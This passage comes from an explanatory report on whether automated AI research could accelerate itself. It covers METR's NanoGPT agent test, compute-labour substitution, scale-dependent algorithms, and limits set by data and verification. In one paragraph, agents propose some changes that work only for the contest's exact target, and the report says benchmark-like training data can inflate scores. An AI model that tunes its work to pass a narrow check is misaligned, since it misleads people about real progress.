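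They also suggest a way to estimate the effect without asking people how productive they feel. Research from 2023 on the trade-off between better models and more computing per task implies that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. This increase raises total research effort in proportion to AI researchers' share of R&D spending. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend just over half of its R&D budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 15%, even spending the whole budget on them would not quite reach it. No company has published this share, but it was probably small in mid-2026, which is consistent with the other evidence that the loop was below the threshold then.

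### Picking the low apples

All these estimates assume that AI effort and human effort lead to the same kinds of improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead assumes that an AI agent cannot make some improvements. It compares the agent to a short robot in an orchard. The robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply, but only people can reach the high ones.

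Let s be the share of apples within the robot's reach, and let A and H stand for how much searching the agent and the people have done. Then

share of apples left = s · e^(−A−H) + (1 − s) · e^(−H)

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and works alone. If it searches until A is 3, it picks about 28.5% of all the apples. Searching the same amount again brings the total to only 29.9%. People would then continue at their old proportional rate from a better starting point.

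In this model, an agent can outperform a person on a small budget without being able to replace one. In the spring of 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent's work on a well-studied problem was worth between a week and a month of professional labour, but a second run wouldn't add the same amount again. For instance, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by around 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these changes by hand, but most were adjustments to existing settings, and he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

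On this view, each new generation of AI brings a one-off jump in progress, and acceleration depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current agents can find. Cunningham and Shetty measure agents' capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. If doubling that length lets agents find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation, the process sustains itself. If doubling it makes few new useful improvements findable, the process stalls until people find more.

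The model leaves out some ways for AI to help. A person and an agent may work faster together than either could alone, and a human discovery may let an agent find new improvements. Frequent releases of new AI models could also make a series of jumps look like steady progress.

### A race to train a small model

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) tested how quickly agents run out of improvements. Cunningham and Shetty also worked on this study, so it isn't independent of their model. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress as people would for the same money. On a smaller budget the agent makes more progress than people would, and on a larger one it makes less.

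The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate how much work this took, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The two contestants had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record, then scaled those estimates up to match the interviews. It estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

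This cost barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. If that is right, β was close to zero over this range. METR found this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also thin, because it rests on two people's memories and an AI model whose estimates agreed only weakly with theirs. In the contest's early months, a 1% improvement had cost only about $200, mainly because contestants could borrow ideas from published research.

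METR then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds. Each model worked alone for up to five days, with 32 GPUs for its experiments and a budget of up to $10,000. METR reran the promising solutions at least 40 times each to separate real gains from luck. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no gains that held up. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the largest gain, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made about 1%.

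The agents' improvements became more expensive as they went on. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain, while the price of human improvements had stayed about the same. Agents also tended to make small adjustments. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas but rejected some that worked only for the exact target in the contest. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training data, which it had found by studying its own timing logs.

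The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000 to find, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. Either way, the agents' gains were small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human labour in the contest.

The test probably understates what agents could do with a better setup. The agents spent 70–90% of the money on experiments, many of them wasteful, though METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have led to much larger gains. AI had already made some of the improvements in the starting program, which left fewer easy ones to find. The test also covers only one small problem, and agents working alone may do much worse than people who use them well.

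The models tested are no longer the newest, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Within the study, the agents' reach grew from nothing with older models to as much as $3,300 with newer ones. Acceleration by the apple-picking route would require each generation to extend that reach by more than the last did, and METR would need results from several more generations on the same problem to tell whether that is happening.

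## Whether computing power limits the loop

An AI researcher can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but testing them requires chips. Better software can give a company more AI researchers, and therefore more ideas, without giving it more chips. If the company generates ideas faster than it can test them, adding AI researchers will help little, and progress will slow to the pace of its experiments.

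### How AI companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs in 2024, based on press reports about figures the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. To train GPT-4.5, it used somewhere between 40,000 and 100,000 high-end chips for three to five months. Even so, most of the R&D money went to trial runs, synthetic data (training material that AI models produce) and models that OpenAI never released.

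That evidence covers only one company in one year. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
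|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to experiment less, because they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Final runs' share of MiniMax's spending also falls to about 12% if its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain, are excluded. So borrowed ideas don't seem to remove the need for experiments. Final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or wait for one another.

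A company that suddenly had 1,000 times as much research labour could not free up many chips for that labour to use. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024 and stopped serving customers, its budget for all other R&D compute would have risen by only about half.

These figures show that companies value experiments, but not how well labour could replace them. A company might spend most of its R&D money on chips because nothing can replace them, or because chips have been a cheaper way to make progress than labour.

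### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one to combine experimental compute, K, and research labour, L, into a single measure of research effort, F:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

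The weight γ measures how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Tadepalli applied to research tasks, here measures how easily labour can replace compute. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company will use σ% more labour per unit of compute. Labour and compute are strict complements when σ is close to 0 and close substitutes when it is large. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

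Suppose that labour and compute have equal weights, compute stays fixed, and only labour increases. The table gives the resulting rise in research effort.

| σ | Labour doubles | Labour rises 1,000-fold | Labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No change | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.40-fold | 17-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 32-fold | No limit |
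| 2 | 1.46-fold | 266-fold | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, a company with a fixed supply of chips could at most double its research effort, however many AI researchers it added. If σ is 2, 1,000 times as much labour on the same chips would produce 266 times as much effort. Duplicated work would further reduce the gain in speed. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort makes discovery less than six times as fast.

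The value of σ also changes the condition for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider a company whose AI can replace human researchers completely and whose chips stay fixed. In the notation of Jones's equation, they find that algorithmic efficiency explodes if

- λ > β, when σ is above 1
- (1−γ)λ > β, when σ is exactly 1
- β < 0, when σ is below 1.

The first line is the condition from the simplest case, in which only labour matters. The last line would require research to get easier as it advances. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since a fixed group of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. So if σ is below 1, the loop must eventually fizzle out. It could still go a long way first, since at a σ of 0.9 the ceiling on effort is 512 times the starting level.

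The middle case, where σ is 1, is also demanding. If a company minimises its costs, 1−γ equals the share of its research budget spent on labour. If that share is a third, the return to research, r, has to be above 3 rather than above 1. Of the software fields for which Erdil and colleagues estimated r, only solvers for logic problems had a central estimate above 3.

This choice strongly affects the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation. They lowered their estimate of r from 4 to 3 to allow for compute that stops growing. If they had divided the original 4 by three and kept their later adjustments, their median would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2, and progress in the typical run would have slowed from the start. The comparison is rough because the two approaches measure research effort slightly differently.

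### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that decade, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per employee, then compute is a good substitute for labour. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ from the equation

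ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, with equal weights and the same amount of compute, 1,000 times as much labour would produce about 330 times as much research effort.

But the right unit may be a frontier-sized experiment rather than a calculation on a chip, because frontier models keep growing and researchers may need to test their ideas on models of nearly the same size. Whitfill and Wu's other version of the formula uses the number of these experiments a company can afford instead of raw compute. Although computing got cheaper, each experiment needed so much more compute that its price rose faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would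 mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

The second version depends on how much compute each company used for research each year, which nobody has published. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. Once the calculation adjusts for training compute, only headcount varies, so the estimate reflects how staff numbers moved with prices, not how many experiments companies chose to run. Epoch AI counts the same spending differently and puts OpenAI's other R&D compute at about nine times the cost of its final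 runs. An error of constant size wouldn't bias the estimates, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make both wrong.

Two smaller problems are that the headcounts include people who don't do research and that some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Even a precise estimate of σ from past data might not apply to automated research. Falling prices encouraged companies to give each employee more compute, whereas automation would greatly reduce compute per unit of labour, with perhaps a thousand times as much labour sharing the same chips. The estimate would apply only if σ stayed the same over that enormous range, which the formula assumes and nobody has tested.

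### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson has argued that AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and making each run more efficient.

Small experiments save a lot of compute if they predict what will happen at full size. When a trial with a thousandth of the compute is good enough, a company can run 1,000 trials with the compute needed for one frontier-sized run. Whitfill and Wu include this saving in their model and show that, if it stays constant, it raises research effort once but doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To keep the loop going, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones.

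Better selection of experiments has a similar limit. Suppose that one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. A researcher with perfect judgement would run only the successful ones and make 20 times as many discoveries with the same chips. Better judgement couldn't raise that number further, although cleverer ideas could still make each success more valuable. AI agents are probably still far from this limit, since many of their experiments in METR's NanoGPT test were wasteful.

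The benefit of more efficient training runs depends on what researchers need to test. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This helps a lot if researchers can learn what they need from a model that only matches last year's best. But the same algorithm also improves the frontier model, which still uses as much compute as before, so researchers who need to experiment at the frontier's full size cannot run any more experiments than before.

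The historical record gives Davidson some support. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the compute used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's total AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. The number of full-sized training runs that the industry had enough compute for therefore probably didn't rise, and may have fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against the view that progress depends strictly on frontier-sized experiments. It doesn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because researchers had far more compute each year for smaller experiments.

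### Testing the objection directly

Whitfill and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that further analysis of old data would settle little and that the debate needed experiments. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many useful innovations each group produced. If groups with a tenth of the compute did almost as well, compute would be less of a bottleneck than it appears. They also proposed testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and wanted to find out how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. They acknowledged that some of these tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

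In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised experiment among the evidence they would like AI companies to provide. They suggested varying both labour and compute, and using AI agents instead of people to make the labour cheaper. METR's NanoGPT test gave agents a real research problem, but every agent had the same 32 GPUs, so the results can't separate the effect of more compute from that of more labour.

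The easiest test, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and a manager probably couldn't tell these apart. A tenfold increase in labour would multiply effort by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 if σ is 2. That difference would be much easier to detect, and a company could arrange a tenfold increase far more easily with AI agents than with people.

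### Algorithms that work better at large scale

Researchers have made more progress on whether results from small training runs carry over to large ones. This question also matters because, if the best algorithms help only in large training runs, a company with fixed training compute might make many discoveries and gain little from them, even with unlimited chips for experiments.

An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the modern components each saved less than half of the compute. The modern components and the switch to the Transformer from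 the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time, together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total gain at this scale was less than 100-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and compared how quickly each improved with more compute. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and no amount of training can bring it below a certain minimum. Gundlach and colleagues found that

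- LSTM: loss above the minimum ∝ (training compute)^−0.067
- Transformer: loss above the minimum ∝ (training compute)^−0.093

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. With these scaling exponents, every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. If this trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage would be about 350-fold.

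A change in how developers divided their compute between model size and training text had a similar effect. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers should train smaller models on more text than a 2020 OpenAI study had recommended. This correction matters more in larger training runs, and by 2023 it was equivalent to using about 3.7 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold at the frontier, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. They estimated a gain of only about 20-fold in ten years, or 1.35-fold a year, for training runs of 10^16 operations, which are tiny by current standards. Cunningham and colleagues cite somewhat higher rates from the same study, 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale, but the gap between the two rates is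 similar.

So a good part of what looked like a steady series of discoveries may have been two discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Suppose a company had no new ideas for several years and only trained ever larger Transformers of the same design. Its algorithms would seem to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they would show no improvement over the Transformers it started with.

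This affects the estimates of whether the loop can sustain itself, because those estimates use past efficiency gains to judge what research effort achieves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the study to compare efficiency gains under growing and fixed compute. Efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at that fixed level would have come from the Transformer. If the slower rate applied to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 26%, rather than 15%, for acceleration to sustain itself.

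The evidence for scale-dependence is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI criticises them for extrapolating their results across five orders of magnitude in compute. Small errors grow over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. They also left out the later stages of training, in which models learn to reason through problems, and did not run experiments on data quality.

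They may even have understated the effect, because they treated the mixture-of-experts design as a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought points to two other studies in which the design's advantage grew with compute, reaching sevenfold in one and 20-fold in the other.

Scale-dependence also makes small experiments less reliable. A researcher who tests a new design on a small model may find it slightly worse than the old one and abandon it, even though it would have been far better at full size. The reverse can also happen, as in a study Forethought cites where filtering the training data helped when compute was scarce but did harm when there was enough.

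A single small test can't reveal this, but a series of tests at different sizes sometimes can. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper improvement with final experiments that took three days on eight GPUs released in 2017. They knew what they were looking for, and nobody has checked an LSTM at the scale of a modern frontier model. Still, these are the kind of experiments Davidson has in mind, ones that need little computing power.

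### What fixed training compute would do

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what scale-dependence could mean for the loop. The usual assumption is that capability, C, is the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T. On that assumption, doubling A is always as good as doubling T. They compare it with

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, in arbitrary units. Capability is then 50 × 100, or 5,000. If AI researchers double A to 100, capability doubles to 10,000. If they double A again, nothing happens, because the company doesn't have enough training compute to use the better algorithms. However good its algorithms become, its capability can't rise above T², or 10,000. If the company then doubled its training compute to 200, capability would jump to 40,000, because the waiting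 algorithms would become useful at once.

In a world like this, automating AI research would bring one burst of progress and then a wait for more chips. The actual limit is probably less sharp. The formula also doesn't specify how far below the ceiling a company is when its compute stops growing, and the burst could be large if the company is far below it.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise an objection to their own formula. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning larger ones. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. If companies could get no more chips, researchers could look for such methods instead, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Davidson and Houlden allowed for part of this problem when they cut r from 3 to 1.7. Nobody knows how much a deliberate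 search for compute-saving methods would find, since no leading company has had to rely on one.

Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction. Each increase in compute makes new kinds of algorithm worth finding, and there may be more of them at large scales than at small ones. A company that stopped adding chips once it had enough for enormous training runs might still have many such algorithms to discover, even if researchers limited to 10^18 operations would have found few.

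Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was still the more capable model, which weakens the idea that capability is tied to the size of the final run. But OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the case doesn't answer the objection about compute for experiments.

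The supply of computing power is growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Even if labour and compute were perfect complements, research effort could still grow as fast as the supply of chips, which depends on factories and power stations as well as on software. The growth in compute also makes the compute objection hard to test. When a company such as Anthropic speeds up its research while adding both AI researchers and chips, outsiders can't tell from its overall rate of progress how much each contributed.

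## Data and tests that come from outside the computer

Even with unlimited chips, a company would need data to train its models and tests to tell whether they had improved. People still produce much of both. If AI can't produce substitutes, AI research will have to wait for people to write, demonstrate and test things.

### What training takes from the world

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, mostly from the web. People wrote this text over decades for their own purposes, and most of it cost AI companies nothing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, imagine someone trying to train GPT-4 on all the text data available in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough chips. They thought AI companies in 2025 were just as short of data on how software engineers work.

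AI companies buy some of the data they lack by paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and sample answers and to explain their reasoning. Models then learn to imitate the answers and explanations. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers.

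Reinforcement learning requires tasks with checkable answers. The model tries each task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers therefore have to build the grader and an environment for the model to act in, such as a copy of a shopping website. A model that always fails learns almost nothing this way, so Erdil and colleagues expect companies to start by training on recordings of professionals at work and move on to reinforcement learning once the model sometimes succeeds.

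AI companies can also train models on what happens when people use them. A programmer may accept a model's code or rewrite it, and the company learns something about real work from either response. But this information arrives only as fast as people act, and the company may never learn whether the code caused trouble a year later.

### What AI can make for itself

AI can already write some of its own training material, called synthetic data. A large model can write examples for a smaller one. A model can also produce many solutions to a mathematics problem, and developers can train it on those that reach the right answer. This can improve the model even though it wrote every solution itself, because checking the answers adds information about which solutions were right.

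Millidge compares Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have practically the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to larger and better-targeted datasets, including a lot of synthetic mathematics and code.

AI can build training tasks too. For example, it can take a working program with thorough tests, insert a bug, and ask another model to fix it. The tests then check the repair, so nobody has to write the task or grade the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think developers are only beginning to learn how to build better training environments, and that AI could help design future ones.

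Such tests cover only part of a software engineer's job. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is much harder to grade whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether it does what a customer wanted but couldn't specify. They compared training in the environments of May 2025 to learning software engineering with no internet access and at most two people to work with. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it benefits if customers think environments are the bottleneck. But human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, which suggests that judging the work is hard to automate.

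AI can't generate the results of experiments that nobody has run. A model could write a thousand realistic reports of a drug trial, but they would contain only what it had already learned about the drug.

### How much progress came from better data

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much AI has improved and subtracting the part that extra compute explains. The remainder includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of it, though he based this on experience and offered little detailed evidence. He proposed testing this by combining old and new training methods with both old and new data while holding compute fixed.

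*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small experiment of this kind. The experiment combined public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model design and training method | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
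| Data | 1.51-fold | 12-fold |
| Both | 1.57-fold | About 15-fold |

Data mattered more than three times as much as model design. The combined gain from the two was about 15-fold, but independent gains would have multiplied to about 44-fold. Although the article describes the gains as mostly independent, either they overlap or the measurements are too noisy to separate them well.

The experiment may also exaggerate the importance of data for frontier models. Its largest training runs used 10^19 operations, about a two-millionth of the number estimated for GPT-4. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. And many improvements in model design matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

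The main reply to the claim that data will run short comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed more than 200 language models. As Cunningham and colleagues report, they argued that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as adding data:

effective data = data efficiency × amount of data

If data efficiency doubles, a model can learn as much from a given collection of text as it previously could from one twice the size. If efficiency keeps rising, the supply of text need not limit progress.

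However, it's hard to tell from this kind of statistical comparison whether models learned more from each word because of better algorithms or better data. Anson Ho, who led the study, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that "algorithmic progress" was a bit of a misnomer because it included better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* quotes him as saying that most software progress might come from data quality. That possibility weakens the 2024 result as evidence that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of data.

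The difference matters because the gains from selecting data are limited. If a tenth of a collection is useful, perfect filtering can make training at most ten times as efficient. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, so much of the later ones' advantage came from better filtering. Improving the learning algorithm has no such obvious limit, and children learn language from far fewer words than models do, which suggests that better algorithms are possible.

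Even if most progress has come from data, AI research does not have to wait for people to supply more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom the article cites, noted that automated researchers could have found many past improvements by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering web text to help only once, but AI might help produce growing amounts of the data that developers use later in training.

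*State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, is more doubtful that AI can take over this work. It describes data research as looking through examples, building intuitions and trying things on a hunch. While developing the language model Tülu 3, for instance, researchers found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. The essay calls this a lucky find that a program could not have reached by steadily raising a score. A reader commented that an AI able to beat people at all of AI research would, by definition, be better at messy data work too. That is true, but it doesn't show how developers could train such an AI if they can't automatically grade the messy work.

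Millidge agrees with Erdil and colleagues that data matters most, but they draw different conclusions. Millidge takes the need for experts to cover one skill after another as a sign that current systems still lack the core of general learning. Erdil and colleagues blame narrow tasks and expect richer environments to produce models that can learn from their own successes and failures on the job. If they are right, companies could eventually stop building a separate environment for each skill by hand, an approach Millidge expects to be slow and extremely expensive.

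### Why cheap checking matters

Suppose a company's model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If an automatic check costs one cent, the company pays $10 for checking per correct solution. If an expert has to spend an hour checking each attempt and charges $50, the company pays $50,000. It can afford to train on thousands of such problems with the automatic check but not with the expert.

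The check also has to be accurate. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad solutions, it will let through about ten of the 999 failures along with the one success. Training on the accepted solutions would mostly teach the model to make mistakes that the check misses.

Mathematics has checks that are both easy to run and accurate. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the rules. This works however strange the argument is and however many attempts failed before it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits automatic verification with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a machine-checked proof, so experts didn't have to trust the AI system that produced it. People still have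 to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and proof checking doesn't show which theorems are worth proving.

A prediction in biology is much harder to check. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* gives the example of an AI system that predicts what a protein does. To check a prediction, researchers have to make the protein and test it in a living system. A better model may make fewer wrong predictions, but researchers still need the test to find out which ones are wrong.

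Machine learning is closer to mathematics than to biomedicine in how much it relies on tests outside the computer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) compares two automated research systems. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, can go from an idea for a machine-learning experiment to a draft paper entirely in software. Google's Co-Scientist proposed and ranked biomedical hypotheses, but human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

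But not every result in machine learning is easy to check, and *State of play of AI progress* argues that the easily measured parts of the field, such as how well a model predicts text, aren't the ones that most limit progress. If so, AI research would accelerate itself most in areas that aren't holding AI back.

### Ideas waiting for experiments

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while 25% reported a shrinking one. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years.

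Checking AI's work also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, explains that checking means reviewing code or a proof in computer science and mathematics, but running the experiment in the physical sciences. Nearly a quarter of all the scientists, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, said that physical experiments or data collection were their main constraint.

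The survey probably overrepresents frequent AI users, because the researchers recruited through online panels. It also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. If most of them are poor, a longer list doesn't mean that science is missing many discoveries. Codreanu suspects that many of the hypotheses are worth considering.

A second study, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), also supports this. It examined about 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that scientists made almost no use of Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI was least able to do, which included most physical work. In the study's economic scenarios, AI at its current ability roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output in these fields could rise 15- or 16-fold. According to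 Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry. Because the scenarios depend on assumptions, they are a better guide to which fields have the fewest physical obstacles than to how fast any field will advance.

Automation could speed up some physical tests. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes laboratories that let AI systems request experiments much as a program calls an online service, and suggests that AI could find suitable patients for clinical trials faster. But the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

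### Narrow and broad capability

AI research could therefore accelerate while much other work doesn't. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration of algorithmic efficiency includes narrow capability, the kind that improves algorithms, but not broad capability, which matters to the rest of the economy.

Better algorithms can still raise broad capability. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it by b%, then

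growth of broad capability = b × growth of algorithmic efficiency

If b stays constant, broad capability accelerates along with efficiency. But b may fall if better algorithms increasingly need data that the company doesn't have. Cunningham and colleagues show that broad capability then accelerates only if

total elasticity + percentage change in b for each 1% gain in efficiency > 1

If b falls by 0.3% each time efficiency rises by 1% in the earlier example with a total elasticity of 1.2, the sum is 0.9, so the growth of broad capability slows. After efficiency has doubled ten times, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, but b has fallen to an eighth of its original value, so broad capability is growing only half as fast as at the start. If b started at 1 and kept falling in this way, broad capability could never rise more than about 28-fold, however efficient the algorithms became.

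The division would be less clean in practice. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to extend to other tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and perhaps to produce breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials. Messier work could lag far behind, and if AI research itself depended on some of it, the lag would slow the loop too.

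Benchmark scores could hide such a lag. *State of play of AI progress* reports that companies commonly pay for training data that looks almost identical to the questions in popular benchmarks. A model's scores may then rise quickly without a similar improvement in its other work.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying only to raise benchmark scores could find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. AI could then learn a new job from a few weeks of experience instead of a purpose-built training environment, and narrow progress could quickly become broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues also describe the opposite possibility, in which AI systems doing narrow research find only narrow improvements and never make the breakthrough needed for broad learning.

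The spillover argument is plausible partly because researchers can do much of the testing of how well algorithms learn from little data on a computer. They can give an algorithm a small dataset and measure how well it handles new examples, so the loop is well suited to finding better ways to learn. But an algorithm that performs well on small sets of text or code may not do so with patients or crops. Even if it did, AI would need fewer observations, but each one would take as long as before. An AI system might learn as much about a new variety of wheat from 20 test plots as an earlier one did from 2,000, but tracking the wheat over five harvests would take just as long.

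## The parts of AI research that people still do

People also limit the speed of AI research, because they still decide what to work on and check many of the results. As AI takes over the rest of the work, these jobs take up a growing share of each project's time.

### Amdahl's law and weak links

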